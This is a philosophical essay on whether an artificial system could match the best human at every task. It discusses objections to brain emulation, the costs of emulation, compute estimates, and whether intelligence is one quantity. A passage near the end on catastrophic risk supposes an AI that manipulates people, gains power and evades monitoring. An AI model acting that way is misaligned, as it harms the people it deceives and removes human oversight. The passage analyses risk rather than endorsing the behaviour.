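The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers misunderstood human skill. In the 1960s and 1970s, most of them tried to write down the facts and rules that an expert uses. Dreyfus argued that experts mostly don't use rules. A good driver doesn't calculate when to brake, and a chess master usually sees a strong move without listing the alternatives.

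Dreyfus also thought that rules could never be enough. "Slow down when the road is wet" has exceptions, and a driver needs to know when they apply. If she used another rule for that, she would need a third rule to apply the second, and so on. At some point she must respond to the situation without a rule, and Dreyfus thought she could do this because she has needs, a body and long experience of the world.

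Dreyfus's argument was a powerful criticism of the programs of the time. In 2010, Chalmers also doubted that anyone would create human-level AI by writing the whole program directly. But Dreyfus's argument has much less force against neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections. A network that recognises cats follows rules of arithmetic, but nobody gave it a rule about whiskers, and it may not contain one.

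A brain emulation would also follow rules only at this lower level. Its program would describe how neurons affect each other and would include no rules for driving. If skill also depends on a body, the emulation could have a simulated body or control a robot.

### Computers and other artificial systems

Chalmers points out that most of these objections are about particular kinds of computer. Dreyfus denies that the brain manipulates symbols according to rules, but it might still work like a neural network. Penrose denies that any computer could do what the brain does, but he regards the brain as a physical mechanism. If it uses uncomputable quantum processes, people might be able to build a device that uses them too. That device could be an artificial intelligence, even though it wouldn't be a computer in the usual sense.

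Even Lucas allowed that people might one day build something too complicated for his argument to apply to. He said that they would then have created a mind rather than a machine, but the choice of word hardly matters to the question of what artificial systems could do.

This reply keeps the conclusion that AI could match the best human, but only by weakening step 2 from the claim that a computer could reproduce the brain's behaviour to the claim that some artificial system could. If Penrose were right, the AI might also lack some useful features of software. We can copy a program perfectly at almost no cost, but we might have to build each of these devices separately.

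### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks their case into steps. The brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer intelligence like ours is to emulate the brain in software. That would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. No such model of a complex system is possible, so AGI is impossible.

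They have several reasons for thinking that complex systems are beyond mathematics. Such a system's behavior can depend on its distant past, and averages over time or space leave out important information. The errors in an approximate model also grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a million doubled every second, it would be about as large as the quantity itself after 20 seconds. They say that turbulence in a fluid is one of the simplest complex systems, and that we can't compute its flows. They think conversation is even less predictable, because no collection of training examples could represent everything people might say.

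Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse the claim that nobody knows a mathematical method for fully modelling complex systems with the claim that no such method could exist. Their argument needs the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. They have no proof comparable to Turing's, which showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They say that success would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

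This shows only that AGI might be possible for all we know. Rapaport's more important reply is that AI doesn't need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. Rapaport suggests comparing the total number of serious accidents that self-driving cars and human drivers have. People also manage in a complicated world with very incomplete knowledge of it. Rapaport thinks incomplete knowledge may even be necessary, since anyone who tried to take account of everything would never act.

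Predicting every swirl behind an aircraft's wing would require knowing the exact state of the air, but engineers can simulate the air well enough to design the wing.

An emulation of a brain could be useful in the same way, because it has to produce good answers rather than the exact answers a particular person would have given.

Rapaport's standard is lower than the one in step 5, though. He thinks an AGI only has to fall within the range of human ability, whereas step 5 requires it to reach the top of that range for every task. His reply defeats the claim that AGI is impossible, but a defender of step 5 also needs a reason to think an imperfect model could preserve exceptional skill. One such reason is that exceptional people keep their skill despite noise in their brains.

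Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language look weaker now than when they made them. They expected machines to miss puns and to answer a cry for help with a routine question. Language models still make mistakes, but judges usually took GPT-4.5 for a human. Its developers built it without a complete mathematical theory of conversation.

### Dualism

Chalmers considers dualism perhaps the most important remaining objection. Dualists believe that the mind, or some part of it, isn't physical. If a non-physical mind affects what the brain does, a simulation of the brain's physics will leave out one of the causes of behaviour. A simulated mathematician might then get stuck on a problem where the real one would have an idea.

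Only some kinds of dualism have this consequence. Some dualists think consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on the brain. If they are right, an emulation would behave just as the person would, whether or not it was conscious. Others might think the mind affects the brain but follows regular laws of its own. If those laws were computable, programmers could add them to the simulation. The objection therefore works only if the mind changes behaviour in ways no artificial system could reproduce.

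Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form of it. The evidence so far suggests the brain is mechanical. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think we couldn't emulate its role. But he doesn't think the matter is entirely settled, because we still know so little about the brain and consciousness. Neurons that regularly fired without any physical cause would be evidence for dualism.

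### A program that exists but is too hard to find

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that finding one by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish it.

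The following table compares a method that needs n³ steps with one that needs 2ⁿ, on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

| Size of problem (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance. If a situation has 1,000 possible responses and a person might give any of 10 of them, random guessing would succeed 1% of the time, so her program only needs to do a little better than that. She doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries.

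The proof connects her task to another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, you receive examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. You have to decide whether some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, given that one of the two is true.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the examples and test the program it produced on new ones. That program would beat chance if a perfect program existed, and otherwise would not. By repeating this a few times, you could solve Hirahara's problem quickly. Since that problem is intractable, she can't have such a method.

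Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems people build in the near future will be "decoys" that may look human but will behave differently under careful testing. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if people could quickly build all the pieces and put them together, they would have a fast way to build the whole.

The main published reply is Guerzhoy's (2024) *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He argues that the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is too hard for a fast method to learn. Dr. Ingenia starts with data about human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on almost any data that a computer could efficiently generate. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn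 every pattern that a computer could efficiently generate, which computer scientists already knew.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is easy.

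Finding human behaviour that really is too hard to learn may not be enough to repair the proof. For example, a person can encrypt a message with a secret key. No program could learn to predict the result from examples that left out the key, but another person couldn't predict it either, so failing to do so hardly makes a program less human-like. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human behaviour.

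His criticism seems right, and it removes the support for the claim that learning human behaviour is intractable. He doesn't claim to have shown that such learning is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

Even a successful proof would not refute the existence argument, because van Rooij and colleagues accept that the program exists. They object to inferring "possible in practice" from "possible in principle", and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Their objection is fair against anyone who treats the five steps as a forecast.

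The proof would also apply only to certain ways of building AI. Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do, whereas someone making a brain emulation would start from the structure of a brain. And she has to imitate people, which isn't necessary for doing a task well, as AlphaGo Zero showed.

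## How far brain simulation has come and what it would cost

Neuroscientists have completely mapped the brain structure of a few small animals, including a worm and a fruit fly. They have built models that reproduce some of what these animals do, but no model yet behaves like a whole worm.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which produces those results through the same internal causes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. It might copy her style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation of her brain would either remember the event or admit that it couldn't.

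Task ability concerns only outputs, so either kind of copy would be enough for the argument that AI could match the best human. But an emulation is more likely to respond correctly in untested situations.

### Worm, fly and mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, a map of which neurons connect to which. The diagram includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical that affects another. About twenty years later, the computer scientist Peter Kassan complained in *Skeptic* that "mapping is not the same as modeling" and that nobody had made a computer model of the worm's nervous system.

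Several teams have since made partial ones. BAAIWorm, from 2024, has 136 of the worm's neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its makers checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and inferred the properties of the others from neurons with similar functions. They had no measurements of synapse strength, so they adjusted the strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The model worm crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag, and removing its synapses makes it move forward less well. It does not sleep, learn or search for mates, as real worms do.

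The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. After the FlyWire project published a full wiring diagram of one in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used the diagram for which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and earlier predictions for whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They took other values, such as the neurons' electrical resistance, from earlier models and recordings of fly neurons. Every neuron in the model adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, and every synapse has the same basic strength. The team chose that strength so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends its mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

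The model's predictions matched 91% of 164 experimental results, most of them about feeding and grooming. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring alone explains a lot about the feeding and grooming circuits. But both circuits were already well understood, and researchers have counted more than 100 distinct behaviours in flies. The model also has no body, so it predicts which neurons will fire rather than how the fly will move.

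The largest mouse model simulates the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), which helped build it. The computer calculates voltages and flows of charged atoms in many separate compartments of each neuron. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports that each second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

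The builders used databases of cell types and connections in the mouse brain, according to GeekWire. No wiring diagram of a whole mouse cortex exists, so they must have inferred most individual synapses. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped synapse by synapse is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* includes an animation of the simulated cortex at rest. The simulation is a feat of computing, but it provides little evidence that the model would behave like a mouse.

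A smaller model is better evidence. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues simulated about 230,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex, 52,000 of them in detail, and compared their responses to moving stripes with recordings from live mice. Later experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. Another study found that the model got the pattern of electrical currents wrong, so its connections had to be adjusted.

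### Why a wiring diagram is not a working model

Suppose a diagram shows that neurons A and B each connect to neuron C by ten synapses, and that C fires when its total input reaches 15. The diagram doesn't show how strong the synapses are, or whether they excite or inhibit C. Here are three possibilities.

| Effect of each synapse from A | Effect of each synapse from B | When C fires |
|---|---|---|
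| +1 | +1 | Only if A and B both fire |
| +2 | +2 | If either fires |
| +2 | −2 | If A fires and B doesn't |

The same wiring gives three different circuits. C's threshold matters too, because with a threshold of 5 the first circuit would behave like the second. Real neurons differ in their thresholds and in many other ways, and the electron microscopes used to make wiring diagrams show very little of the chemistry behind these differences.

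Neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread to cells with no direct connection. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring would predict because of this communication outside synapses.

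A wiring diagram also records the brain at only one moment. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and a model without the rules for these changes can't learn. A model of a mathematician's brain might give the answers she could have given when she was scanned, but it couldn't work through a long proof without remembering the previous page.

To fill these gaps, researchers have to record from living brains, which is harder than mapping dead ones. They can slice and photograph a preserved brain for years, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. The record in mice is about a million neurons out of 70 million. Light scatters so much in brain tissue that microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Even good recordings may not be enough, because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity.

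Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to study small animals first and learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules. Researchers could then apply what they learn to larger brains, where they can't record everything. Nobody knows yet how well this would work.

### The price of a map

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than a young fish's, so they would cost more to map at today's prices.

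Most of the expense has been paying people to correct the computer's tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing another $7–21 billion. Newer AI methods make far fewer mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues think these methods have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. If so, a wiring diagram of a mouse brain might cost hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions. A human one would still require at least 2 zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of images.

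### How much detail?

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires a list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of how the brain produces intelligence. This leaves open which parts to include, so their roadmap describes a series of levels of detail, from coarse to fine.

The table lists some of these levels, with the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed. The estimates are taken from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). They are in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer does each second.

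| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and its synapses | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents within each neuron | Between 10^18 and 10^25 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Amounts of different proteins | Between 10^25 and 10^43 |
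| Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

The fly model is at the spiking level, and the worm and Fugaku models are at roughly the electrophysiology level. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to expect that an emulation would need a level of detail between spiking networks and the metabolome. People who attend such a workshop may be unusually hopeful about emulation. The estimates are also rough. Carlsmith notes that the spiking figure doesn't fit the method used for other levels, which would give 10^15 synapses × 10 operations × 1,000 steps per second, or 10^19 operations per second.

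One participant, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, later said that the document wasn't really a roadmap. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he objects that the document is almost entirely about capturing the brain's structure and neglects how to work out what an unknown component does. He thinks we can't say what level of detail is necessary until we solve that problem. The worm is evidence for his view, since its structure has been available for forty years and the people simulating it still have to guess most of the rules.

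### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to do any task a human brain can do, whether or not the program works like a brain. He compares this to estimating how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge by studying an existing steel bridge. The resulting estimate of computing power may be far above the minimum needed.

His main method is to count the signals that pass between neurons. In a simple version by the physicist Max Tegmark, 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each fire about once a second, which makes 10^15 signals a second. If each signal takes one operation to model, simulating the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and if each takes 100, it takes 10^17. Another method starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. Physics sets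 a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which would limit the brain to about 10^22 bit erasures a second.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. He warns that neuroscientists don't agree on this, that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures, and that the right software may be very hard to create.

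His estimate is for one brain, and he excludes a "superbrain" that performs every task as well as the best human at it. Step 5 of the argument requires something like a superbrain. A computer that stored an emulation of each expert and ran one at a time would need much more storage, but not much more speed.

### One data centre, many brains?

A large AI data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, would have 10^20 FLOP/s in total. These are round numbers, and real programs usually achieve well under a chip's top speed. If the data centre could use all of this computing power at once, it would have enough for 100,000 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. If a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s, the data centre could run only one, at a tenth of normal speed.

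It would need about 28 hours to simulate each second of thought at the metabolome level, and about three quadrillion years at the level of single molecules.

Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron in a mouse model. At that rate, a model of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. If each chip has 288 gigabytes, like the leading chip they mention, the data centre has about 29 petabytes, enough for 11 to 22 brains rather than 100,000. Human neurons may also need more memory than mouse neurons.

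The Fugaku simulation is another reason for caution about the low estimates. Fugaku can do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the simulation ran 32 times slower than a real cortex, so running it at normal speed would take up to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Scaling from ten million neurons to 86 billion gives about 10^23, a hundred times more than Carlsmith's 10^21. This is an upper limit, because the program may have used only part of the machine's power. The simulation also models voltages inside each neuron, which may be unnecessary for doing what the brain does.

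### Does any of this bear on what is possible?

An emulation that cost trillions of dollars would still be possible, so the expense matters mainly to forecasts. The failure to emulate a worm is very weak evidence that a computer can't reproduce everything a worm's neurons do. Nobody has measured most of the worm's synapse strengths or included its neuropeptides in a model, so we would expect the models to fall short even if a computer could.

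Failed simulations would be more informative if researchers had better data. In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to find out how each one responds to its inputs. If a model built from those measurements still didn't behave like a worm, something would be missing from it. The missing element would much more likely be an overlooked chemical than the uncomputable physics Penrose proposes, but repeated failures of this kind would start to count as evidence for his view.

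A success would be stronger evidence. A simulated worm that behaved correctly in situations its makers hadn't used to adjust it would show that a computer can reproduce what a small living nervous system does. The fly model's correct predictions are already modest evidence of this kind. A critic could still say that human brains contain something worms and flies lack, but an emulated mouse would make that harder to defend. If an emulated mathematician proved theorems as well as the original, there would be little reason left to doubt step 2.

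## Whether the argument needs a single scale of intelligence

Suppose a computer could reproduce what any brain does, so that for each task some program does as well as the best human. Pinker, Kelly and LeCun could accept this and still deny that an AI could be more intelligent than everyone, because they don't think intelligence is a single quantity. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this kind of view pluralism. They contrast it with realism, the view that intelligence is one universal capacity that we can measure in every system. They argue that AI researchers mostly leave their view unstated, although it affects how they interpret evidence.

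Both pluralists and realists can accept that AI could match the best human at every task, because that claim requires comparing systems only one task at a time.

### Task-by-task superiority in symbols

Let s(A, t) be how well system A performs task t. System A has task-by-task superiority over system B if

s(A, t) ≥ s(B, t) for every task t.

Let h(t) be the highest score any person gets on task t. Step 5 of the argument is the claim that some possible AI has s(AI, t) ≥ h(t) for every task t.

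Each comparison is within one task, so the result would be the same if examiners marked diagnosis out of 1,000 instead of 100. The weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider arbitrary don't matter either. If A does at least as well as B on every task, B can't have a higher weighted average unless some of the weights are negative.

Task-by-task superiority leaves many pairs unranked. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven. Einstein was better at physics and Beethoven at composing, so neither was superior at every task, and common sense doesn't give an answer either. Common sense does rank some of the other unranked pairs. For example, most people would call a physicist more intelligent than a pocket calculator, even though the calculator is better at long division.

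Matching the best human at every task is also different from being superintelligent. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) charts an imaginary superintelligence that beats a human in 17 of 20 areas of ability. That is enough to count as "virtually all" areas, but it would fail step 5 because of the other three. But step 5 only requires a tie, whereas a superintelligence has to be far better than humans.

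### From one task to all tasks

Step 4 of the argument combines all the programs into one system. The simplest way to do this is to store an emulation of the best person at each task, along with a dispatcher program that passes each request to the right emulation. About eight billion people are alive, so the number of emulations would be finite even though people keep inventing new tasks.

The dispatcher has to assign tasks accurately. Suppose the best physician diagnoses 92% of patients correctly and the best mathematician 20%. If the dispatcher sends one patient in 20 to the mathematician, the system's success rate falls to 88.4%, below the physician's. But hospital receptionists don't make that mistake, so a dispatcher as good as a receptionist wouldn't either. For an unfamiliar task, the dispatcher could give several emulations a practice example and choose the one that did best. That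 would take time, so a task with a tight deadline would need a fast computer.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, raises the worry that different kinds of intelligence might not combine well. In its model, a system is scored out of 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and its power is the product of the three scores. A social specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, and so does a spatial specialist with 5, 100 and 5. If they combined perfectly, the result would score 100, 100 and 5, with a power of 50,000. But if their abilities interfered with each other, the combination might score only 21, 21 and 5, with a power of 2,205, which is less than that of either specialist alone.

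This is a problem for merging two minds into one, but a dispatcher keeps them separate. It gives social tasks to one specialist and spatial tasks to the other, and each works as well as before.

Some tasks need several skills at once. A comment under the post gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's, where the planner has to divide his time between charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. A dispatcher could send these jobs to a courtier, a shipwright and a naval officer, but none of them would know how to balance one job against another. However, the system only needs to emulate the best human expedition planner, who has all the necessary skills in one brain. It would need to combine specialists only to plan better than any human.

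**Tasks for teams.** No individual could have carried out the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Step 5 compares an AI with the best individual, so on a strict reading it doesn't cover such tasks. To match a team, a computer could run an emulation of every member and let them talk to each other. The emulations would have the original team's quarrels and blind spots, but they would still match its performance. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. A computer could do the project's thinking at that rate by running the emulated team about 160 million times faster than the original, without making anyone cleverer.

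Whether a team of emulations counts as one AI is partly a matter of definition, as Good said of linked machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, much as instances of today's language models do.

**Bodily tasks.** An emulated surgeon can't remove a real appendix without hands. In reply to a similar worry, Chalmers says that an AI can have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems, or that we could simulate a body and its surroundings along with the brain. A simulated body is enough when the result is information, so a simulated violinist could play through a loudspeaker. Surgery needs a robot with hands as sensitive and precise as a person's. Such a robot seems possible, but its possibility is an extra premise that doesn't follow from facts about brains. Anyone who doesn't want to defend that premise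 can limit step 5 to cognitive tasks.

People sometimes want a human to do a task. A letter from a grandmother matters to a child partly because she wrote it. An AI could write the same words, and if only the output counts, it would have matched her. If the task is to write a letter as a human being, no AI can do it, but that is true by definition and isn't a lack of ability. Comforting a bereaved person is a less clear case, because the comfort may depend on believing that the speaker has also lost someone. An AI that admitted to being a machine might then comfort people less than the best human does, even with the same words. That would be a real but narrow exception to step 5.

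### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers shows how to state Good's idea of an intelligence explosion without a general measure of intelligence. The idea seems to need a scale, because some quantity has to explode, but Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities.

- G is a capacity that helps to build systems with more G. If one system has 10% more G than another, it can build systems with at least 10% more G than the other can.
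- H is a capacity that we care about and that rises with G.

Programming ability could be G, and scientific reasoning could be H. Suppose the best human programmers score 100 at programming and can write a program that scores 110. That program is 10% better than they are, so it can write one that scores at least 121, which can write one that scores at least 133. After 49 steps, the score passes 10,000, a hundred times the human level.

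No other ability has to improve for this to happen. Chalmers points out that the first system could even be far below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself or build better systems. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) similarly argues that an intelligence explosion requires progress only in the areas relevant to increasing intelligence. It adds that focusing on specific tasks makes the risk easier to assess, because we can define and measure performance on them more precisely.

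Programming ability may not grow like this. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the explosion lack support and that Chalmers's defence of them fails. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the one before, programming ability would level off about 21% above the human level.

Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher suggested to him, in which a "superteacher", who teaches better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". One likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. These objections concern the growth of G, and they would apply even if intelligence were a single quantity.

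The link between G and H is another weak point in the argument. The table below shows three ways scientific reasoning might change if programming ability exploded. The human level is 100 for both.

| Programming ability (G) | Science (H) if it keeps pace | Science if it lags | Science if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 198 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | just under 200 |

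If science lags as in the table, a hundredfold improvement in science requires a ten-thousandfold improvement in programming, which takes 97 steps instead of 49. Chalmers's argument still works, because it only requires that enough G eventually produces any level of H. It fails if science levels off, because AIs could then become extremely good at programming but never more than twice as good as us at science. They might be very good at breaking into computers, but we couldn't expect them to cure every disease.

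Chalmers replies that G and H only need to rise together in some type of system that we can build, rather than in every possible system. He also replies that a system with more G doesn't need more H itself if it can build another system with more H. For example, the engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't have beaten Kasparov at chess, but their machine did.

The second reply works well for chess, because the engineers could watch the machine play and see whether it was improving. A brilliant programmer with poor scientific judgement would find it harder to tell whether a program was a good scientist, and the experiments needed might take years. Chalmers regards the strength of these correlations as an open question, but he suspects that enough capacities will be correlated to make an intelligence explosion interesting.

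### A bundle of abilities instead of a number

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No." They accept that more computing hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason to think AI will get stuck close to the human level, because biological brains have limitations that machines lack. They add that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that an AI could be just as far ahead of us.

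This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a large gap requires a single scale, but it isn't evidence that such a gap will open between machines and people. Our advantage over chimpanzees also doesn't extend to every task. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter post, concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than us in very specific ways, but argues that this no longer matters, since humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because we let them.

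The post recommends *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that "largeness" could mean height, volume, weight or infinitely many other things, so every machine will be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others. A cargo ship is larger than a person on all the usual measures, so this reasoning must be wrong. The parody rebuts the view that having many measures makes it impossible to exceed humans on all of them. But height, volume and weight tend to increase together, and a pluralist can reply that mental abilities might not.

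Alexander thinks that mental abilities are correlated enough to make "intelligence" as useful a word as "strength". In his essay, he describes ordinary concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, we mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and many other things. The word "strength" is useful even though we may not be able to say whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other might lift more. But if strong arms had nothing to do with a strong grip or with winning fights, we should stop using the word.

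Alexander then describes a "strength explosion". Suppose someone puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. Nobody needs an exact definition of strength to understand this, and Alexander thinks an intelligence explosion makes sense in the same way. He says this shows only that the idea is coherent, not that an explosion will happen. He expects larger AI systems with more training data to surpass humans in many ways, but perhaps not in every way.

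One critic replied by imagining a "football quotient" that combines all the skills of a good footballer. It would be a useful measure for people. But GPT-4 would probably do very well on a written football test despite being unable to play at all, and a trained monkey might do the reverse. The critic thinks people's abilities are correlated largely because nearly everyone has the same basic equipment, such as sight, long-term memory and language. AI systems differ much more, so it isn't helpful to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

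Another reader agreed that AI systems may have no general factor, except perhaps the amount of computation behind them. But this reader argued that the case for an intelligence explosion is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of capacities.

That seems too optimistic if the abilities in the bundle can improve at different rates. Replacing "intelligence" with a list of capacities weakens the argument only slightly if programming and science improve together. But if science levels off while programming keeps improving, the argument no longer supports most of what made the explosion important.

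### Which risks depend on correlated abilities?

Arguments about catastrophic risk combine several claims, and only some of them require different abilities to rise together.

| Claim | Does it need abilities to rise together? |
|---|---|
| Some possible AI matches the best human at every task | No, because one system could hold separate programs |
| AI could become far better than people at building AI | No, if the relevant skill can improve itself |
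| It would then become far better at science and strategy too | Yes, unless it can build other systems that are |
| AI could help someone cause a disaster | No, because one dangerous skill might be enough |
| AI could take power from humans and keep it | Not necessarily, but it probably needs several skills, which developers could train separately |
| Success on one kind of test is a warning about other abilities | Yes |

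*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends focusing on specific dangerous abilities rather than on AGI, because AI is much better at some tasks than others and there will be no clear moment when it becomes "general". It lists three such abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI with only the cyberattack or virology ability could be dangerous if a person supplied the other skills. Autonomous AI research is a natural candidate for Chalmers's G.

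*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that the most dangerous AI might have an overwhelming advantage in one ability and only the bare minimum of the others. A commenter imagines an AI that is very good at manipulating people and gaining power, but stupid about what to do after taking over. Such an AI would be a disaster even though it fell far short of step 5.

A commenter on the newsletter post argues that an AI attempting something very large will run into trouble with things it does badly, which is a reason to doubt that one strength would be enough. The commenter thinks this makes a catastrophe look stranger than people expect but doesn't rule it out, because an AI can learn to avoid its weaknesses, just as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. To exploit a weakness, people would have to find it and stop the AI from working around it.

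Uncorrelated abilities would also make AI harder to monitor. If an AI's skill at mathematics were a poor guide to its skill at virology, developers would have to test each dangerous ability directly, and they could miss any that nobody had thought of yet.

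## Whether abilities rise together in people and in AI systems

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence" caused it. AI researchers now look for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of questions, as a mental test.

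### The general factor in people

Suppose many people take five tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. People who score one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the mean on one test will then average half a standard deviation above the mean on each of the others.

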